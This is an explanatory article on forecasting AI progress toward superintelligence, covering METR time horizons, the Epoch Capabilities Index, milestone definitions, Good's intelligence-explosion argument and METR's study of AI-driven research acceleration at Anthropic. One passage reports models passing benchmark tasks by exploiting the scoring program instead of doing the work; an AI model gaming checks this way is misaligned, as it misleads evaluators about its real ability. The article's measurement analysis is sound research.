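# Forecasting how fast AI will go from today's frontier models to superhuman systems

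## What exactly is being forecast, and in what units?

AI capability forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach stated levels of ability, and how fast it will move from one level to the next. They start from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train at great expense. Most of the forecasts that attract attention end with a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. People have made such predictions for decades. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a pioneer of comparing computers with the brain, predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999.

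Current forecasts are decades apart. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Academics surveyed in 2023 gave much later dates, and the wording of the question changed those dates by almost seventy years, even though most readers would think the two versions described much the same event. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

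Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can refer to different events, so a date for one does not apply to the others. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of these events: a system gaining a particular capability, AI visibly affecting the physical world, AI research no longer involving people, and human decisions no longer changing the outcome.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

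Timelines are about how long it will be until AI reaches a named milestone, while takeoff speed is about how long AI takes to get from one milestone to a much higher one.

Two forecasters might both expect AI to take over programming at the leading companies in 2030, but one expects superintelligence in 2031 and the other in 2045. They agree on the timeline but disagree about takeoff. They would give a government quite different advice, because a slow takeoff leaves time to study the intermediate systems and react to accidents. Forecasters can also agree that takeoff will last a year but disagree by a decade about when it will begin.

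Forecasts can differ even within a single team. Eli Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, run the same model with different settings. One setting controls how quickly AI systems gain research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. When Lifland put his own value for that setting into Kokotajlo's version, the forecast time from automated programming to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to the AI Futures Project.

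Forecasts also measure takeoff from different starting points. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, starts when AI surpasses the best human AI researchers. The AI Futures Project often starts from the automation of coding, which comes earlier. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly uses the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. A "two-year takeoff" therefore means little unless the forecast states its start and end points.

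Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay the impact of a very capable system for decades. To measure impact, he borrows a test from Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 24 years to double at current growth, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history. Davidson thinks impact probably matters more, but capabilities are easier to forecast because fewer things influence them.

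Forecasts disagree about whether an earlier arrival of human-level AI goes with a faster takeoff. In Davidson's report, for a fixed difficulty of reaching human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because the weaker systems along the way must have done little to speed up progress. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, an earlier arrival goes with a faster takeoff. The usefulness of AI in research varies from run to run, and where it is high, it shortens both the time before takeoff and the takeoff itself. Kokotajlo, a member of the project, doubts this correlation because if AI arrived late, vast amounts of computing hardware would already be available to speed up the takeoff.

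### The milestones

The AI Futures Project supplies the most widely used ladder. The wording below combines its versions of 2025 and 2026.

| Milestone | What the AI could do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the software engineering at a leading AI company | The company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Every part of AI research, including the choice of what to study | The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
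| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | It could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

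The test for the automated coder compares a company without human programmers with one without AI. A company could pass it while its programmers were still doing useful work. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects forecaster Ajeya Cotra's terms for the different stages. "Adequacy" is the point where machines can just barely keep a field going by themselves. At "parity", removing the AIs would hurt more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. The automated coder is a parity milestone, but headlines about "full automation" of coding tend to suggest supremacy.

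The definitions also limit how much computing power a system may use. In the 2025 version, an automated coder may use up to 5% of the company's computing power, and a superhuman AI researcher may use up to 1% for its research work. A system that needs more than this to do the job does not count.

The lower two levels concern AI research, and the upper two concern everything else, from law to engineering. The AI Futures Project admits that its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough. The top of the scale is also extrapolated from the human range. For its superintelligent AI researcher, a level between the second and third rows, the group measures ability in standard deviations, a unit of distance from the average. If the company's best researcher were three standard deviations above the median researcher, the AI would have to be nine above, a level nobody has observed.

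Some milestones have also kept their names while their definitions changed. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, required a superhuman AI researcher to match the company's best researchers as if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The later version drops both multipliers, so a forecast made in 2025 is for a harder target than one made in 2026 for the milestone of the same name.

Finally, each milestone describes what AI could do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation or slow adoption might lead a company to keep employing people for research that AI could already do.

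### The measures

Forecasters need a way to measure progress between now and those milestones. One measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

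The AI Futures Project takes the horizon to mean that it makes sense to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than the horizon and to use the model for much shorter ones. On this reading, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals always stays finite, so there will always be some longer task at which people do better. For that reason Kokotajlo prefers, on theoretical grounds, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, though he worries about how much weight the whole approach puts on one measure.

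The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Points on such an index have no everyday meaning, and a ten-point gain doesn't measure how much more useful a model is in a laboratory or an office. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use the ECI for their estimates but concede that both it and the time horizon have flaws.

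Other measures describe what goes into a model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues use one simple measure of efficiency, based on the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text. They estimate that efficiency on this measure rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year. They add that a fuller account would consider what models can do after training and whether new methods help large models more than small ones.

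Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses four times as much training compute and methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold, and it should get about the same result as the old methods would have produced with twelve times the compute. Effective compute matters to forecasters because its two factors grow in different ways. Increasing training compute takes chips, power stations and money, while better algorithms come from research, which AI might do.

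Even this unit can be misunderstood. In a 2025 pilot forecasting study, METR defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of growth in effective compute, but some participants' written reasons suggested that they had understood the term differently.

Uplift is how many times more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI's help than without it. Doubling every researcher's productivity would normally less than double the rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and faster programming does not supply more of it. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is much bigger than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

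### A higher level, a faster rate, a rising rate

If the best AI model scores 100 on an index and the top score rises by 10 points a year, the top score will be 140 in four years, but the rate of progress will be the same.

Suppose a model scores 100 and has been gaining 10 points a year. If that rate doubles once and stays there, the model reaches 180 after four years. Each year now brings as much progress as two years did before, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to keep up, but doubling the rate is not by itself an explosion because progress doesn't keep getting faster. If the rate instead doubles every year, the model gains 20, 40, 80 and 160 points and reaches 400, making thirty years of progress at the original rate in four years.

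*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and found that the yearly gain on the AECI had risen from about 15 points to about 29 since October 2025. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold increase in speed, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Two rates are not enough to tell whether progress sped up once or has begun to accelerate continuously, and these possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

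What counts as steady progress depends on the scale. On a points index, it means the same number of points each year. On effective compute, which grows by multiplication, it means the same percentage increase each year, and an acceleration is a rise in that percentage. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The conditions for it depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In looser use, the phrase means an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Something would stop the process first, though perhaps only after an enormous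 rise.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who argued for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
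4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's last step does not follow from the one before it without a further premise about the size of the gains. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the time before, gaining 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The chain never ends and every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise of this kind, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity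 to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like that holds is an empirical matter, and Cunningham and colleagues criticize Good's word "unquestionably" because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion. The argument also does not include a timescale. Each round of design and training takes time, and if the rounds are long enough, even large gains would look gradual.

Good also started his argument from a machine already more intelligent than any person. Today's forecasters are more interested in the earlier period when AI does part of the research and people do the rest.

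### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the meaning of that term has drifted a lot. METR researchers distinguish three uses. Some people apply it whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A third group, including Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reserves it for AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark has since described a "prosaic" version alongside this "maximalist" one: a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity.

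In the broadest sense, recursive self-improvement is under way whenever an engineer uses a model to help write code for training the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explicitly uses this sense, and includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. In the narrowest sense, it begins only when the loop runs without people. Two well-informed observers can therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started there. Technical papers use terms just as loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover fundamentally different ambitions, from a system that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

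*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. A program need not rewrite itself, and the paper also counts better training data and teams of specialised AI systems as routes to self-improvement, alongside better code and chip designs.

How autonomous the loop is and how strong it is are separate questions. Progress could slow at a company that hands all its research to AI, if each improvement proved harder to find than the last, while gains could compound for years at a company that keeps people at every stage. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a test of whether each system helps build a next one that is better at making improvements, meaning that it needs less work for a similar step forward or gets further on the same resources. Faster progress would not show that a chain of systems meets this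 test, because progress can speed up even while each step takes more work, if enough extra work goes in.

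## How far does extending the measured trends take us?

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot a measure of capability against time, fit a line to the data and extend it. This requires no theory of why capability rises and no estimate of how much research AI already does. Most forecasts of this kind in 2026 use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How METR builds a time horizon

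METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and can be scored automatically by a program. According to its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

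Next, the AI model attempts every task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs from certain success to certain failure) to the results. In one form, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and k sets how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a k of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

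The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8 on the same curve. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, and a sixteenth if k is 0.5, because success then falls off more gradually.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

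### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The ECI addresses a different problem, which is how to compare models across benchmarks. A benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they score close to 100% on it, and few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, along with how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. The expected score follows another logistic curve, based on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

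Epoch can compare models A and C even if they never took the same test, as long as each has a test in common with model B. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice taking AI risk into account, counted 37 benchmarks in the index in the spring of 2026. His best guess was that mathematics strongly influences Epoch's scores at the top end, while Anthropic's own version gives more weight to coding and to agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

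### Where the two series stand

METR's time-horizon estimates have risen from seconds to most of a working day and beyond. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last is METR's lower bound.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
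| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace might have picked up in 2024. In January 2026, a re-estimate of 14 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 196.5 days the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, at 131 days about sevenfold, and at 89 days about 17-fold.

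The ECI also rose faster from early 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch currently estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The higher rate may reflect a slight speed-up, or it may reflect the different starting date and set of tests.

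The two series agree fairly well. Among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, that implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. However, both measures follow many of the same models and lean towards work that a computer can check, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

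### Extending the line

If the horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026, it would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month (167 hours) and just under seven times to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | One work-month (167 hours) | One work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196.5 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

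All three rates come from the same measurements, yet the earliest and latest dates they give for a work-year horizon are two years apart. The starting horizon matters less than the rate. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, which is consistent with the lower bound of 16 hours, every date would be one doubling time earlier, or between three and six and a half months.

The calculation assumes that whatever drove the past trend, including growth in spending on computing power, will continue at the same pace, and that feedback from AI research will not change the trend. It also assumes that a task a hundred times as long is harder in the same way that earlier hundredfold increases were. A model that reaches the last column would succeed about half the time at a well-specified programming problem that takes a newcomer a year. That level of performance does not meet the AI Futures Project's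 definition of an automated coder or a superhuman researcher, so forecasters have to add further assumptions to get from this result to either one.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year and argues that at least one of three things must be true: models could exhaust these benchmarks without reaching general intelligence, the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, or general intelligence will arrive in the late 2020s. The post's guess was a slowdown. On this account, companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, from a small share of their computing budgets. They can't keep multiplying it once it makes up a large share. Even if growth then returned to doubling every seven months, two fast years would have left horizons about ten times as long as they would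 otherwise have been.

### How solid are the measurements?

METR needs a model to fail some tasks before it can estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the interval around its estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. If that task length doubles every 131 days, the gap between 5 and 66 hours equals sixteen months of progress. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take the warnings about "extremely noisy" results seriously.

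The problem became worse with Mythos Preview. METR added the model to the chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Todd had inferred a horizon of around 40 hours from Anthropic's index, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the same index to get 87 hours. The longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours, as Todd noted, so the set can't be used to distinguish between these estimates.

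The dates also depend on the success rate chosen. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and Lee's later 50% figure for the same model is 12 hours. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about four hours. Starting from that horizon, the work-year is two doublings further away, and the range in the table moves to between May 2028 and January 2031.

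A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can easily check an AI's work and try again, but even 80% is low for a company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends have been. Readers who discussed *METR Time Horizons* were less sure. They pointed out that the 50% and 80% values had moved together for years, but that in early 2026 the 50% values jumped while the 80% values followed the earlier trend. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

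Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people then decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 long tasks, four of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the cheats count as passes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if METR drops those tasks. Near the top of the range, where there are few tasks, this choice can change the measured horizon a lot. The right choice is not obvious, because we don't know whether a model that cheated could have done the work honestly.

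Critics also doubt METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR based them on a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR says that its times are probably too long. The people it hires have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an employee who knows the code might finish it much sooner. If every time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unaffected. Witkin's broader conclusion therefore holds only if the error changes with task length, or if the tasks differ from real work in ways that matter more as they get longer.

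Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an error that changes with task length. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, while difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

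If Fithian is right, progress since o1 has accelerated by more than the time horizons suggest. Between GPT-4 and o1, models took 21 months to cross most of a flat stretch, where longer tasks are not much harder. Their time horizon then rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in 14 months, over a harder stretch. But his result also weakens the case for extending the trend to a work-year. METR's method missed this flat stretch, and nobody has measured how difficulty rises with human time at hundreds of hours.

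### Does the curve bend upwards?

Each step up the vertical axis of METR's chart multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the line bends upwards, and the dates in the table are too late.

METR compared how well several curves fit the data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A steady exponential fit much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, as METR concedes, so the data could not rule out a later plateau.

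The main theoretical reason to expect the trend to bend upward is that skills carry over from shorter projects to longer ones. A model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish a project of several weeks should need little more for one of several months, so the later doublings ought to come more easily. A reader of Todd's essay replied that a junior programmer who can be left alone for weeks to build a large feature is still a long way from leading a project of a million lines of code over several years. The reply weakens the argument but does not settle the question, because people's careers may be a poor guide to how AI systems learn.

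In April 2026, Todd wrote that Mythos Preview would be well ahead of the trend if METR found an 80% horizon of about six hours. METR later charted four hours, which was still roughly two doublings above Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Todd suspected that chance or an unusually large training run explained the jump better than a lasting change did.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much depends on that judgement. If the horizon had doubled every month after Mythos Preview, it would have grown from that model's 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work. The author called the scenario unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. By November, OpenAI was reporting that its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

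Even if the trend clearly bent upward, people could still disagree about what was accelerating. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but no unit of AI capability is constant in this way, so a small gain on a benchmark can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, a curve can show that AI is improving faster at the tasks METR has timed, but not that intelligence itself is accelerating. This is less of a problem for forecasters when the milestone they care about is on the same scale as the data, but few milestones are.

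### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Almost none require the AI to work with others or use a scarce resource sparingly, and a single mistake rarely means failure. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

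METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to areas outside software, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed greatly between areas. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Progress may also be accelerating less in subjects where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted those subjects, partly because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether an answer is right.

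In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He used OpenAI's records of how often its agents complete researchers' tasks, and a similar chart from Google DeepMind, to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he inferred from ECI scores and METR's data were far longer: roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). He also found that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

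Those two claims have different consequences for the forecast. A fixed thirty-three-fold gap only delays it by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling. A difference in growth rates matters more, because the delay increases every year.

Part of the fixed gap comes from which people METR timed. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might do METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as they did. A full tenfold correction would shrink his gaps to about three- or fourfold. He treats the remainder as evidence of how messy real work is, which agrees with what METR found when it scored work more strictly.

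An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could have completed because the instructions were ambiguous or a tool was broken. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a k of 1, that lowers the measured 80% horizon by 75%, but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for this problem, and says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change any of his main conclusions.

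The growth rate is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update that Naam used, estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting curves like METR's to these four numbers, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196.5 days. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

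A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest task in either band. But the calculation suggests that Naam and the trend-followers could both be reading the evidence correctly, because agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing at a fraction of short ones. Whether this undermines the forecasts depends on why they fail at the short tasks. If the causes are vague requests and broken tools, companies can fix them or work around them. But if the agents are unreliable in a way that more training doesn't fix, a long 50% horizon will overstate what a company can safely delegate to them.

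Records of real work have weaknesses that benchmarks don't. OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person instead of timing people doing them. The company also warns that the mix of tasks changes, because researchers may delegate different work as the models improve. If they hand over harder problems, success rates will understate the gains. Tasks can also count as successes when a person had to step in. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

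Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent described by a single "research horizon" of two hours may be good enough to run unattended at one job and close to useless at another.

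Other tests of real work also give reason not to read the indices too literally. Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Because this result shows only whether the models met one institute's standard, it is weak evidence of how close they came or how quickly they are improving.

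METR has responded to the same criticism by changing its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. That growth is evidence against the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast, at least for work that a computer can check.

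The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, and METR's own employees judged the first, but designing useful evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job. Forecasters have no trend to extend for that work, because when every attempt fails, they cannot tell from the results whether a model is nearly good enough or years away.

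## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Time horizons and benchmark scores show how good models have become but not why, which matters for forecasting. If a burst of spending produced the recent gains, progress should slow when spending levels off. If AI did part of the work, better models should speed up progress further. The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI.

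### What METR could see

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training runs, headcount, measures of how Anthropic's methods had improved, and the amount the company spent on running AI agents. It also held about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

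In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

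Someone who saw the full report might come away with a higher or lower estimate, because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Zvi Mowshowitz, however, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence.

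METR also disclosed pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and later declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check had little to do with the speed of progress, but its cancellation shows that METR could examine only what the company agreed to show it.

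### How large is the speed-up?

METR's main measurement is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

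METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and the evidence that Anthropic removed. The team disagreed somewhat, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

| Estimate of how much faster progress has become | Figure |
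|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The confidence interval reflects noise in the scores but not METR's choice of method, which matters more at the lower end. Under the least favourable choices, progress sped up by only 10%, which few people would have noticed.

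The estimate also depends heavily on models that the public has never used. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card (the technical document released with that model) because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR calls these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

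When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent speed-up comes from later scores reflecting ability more accurately. Another explanation it offered is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the scores of Anthropic's models a better guide to real ability.

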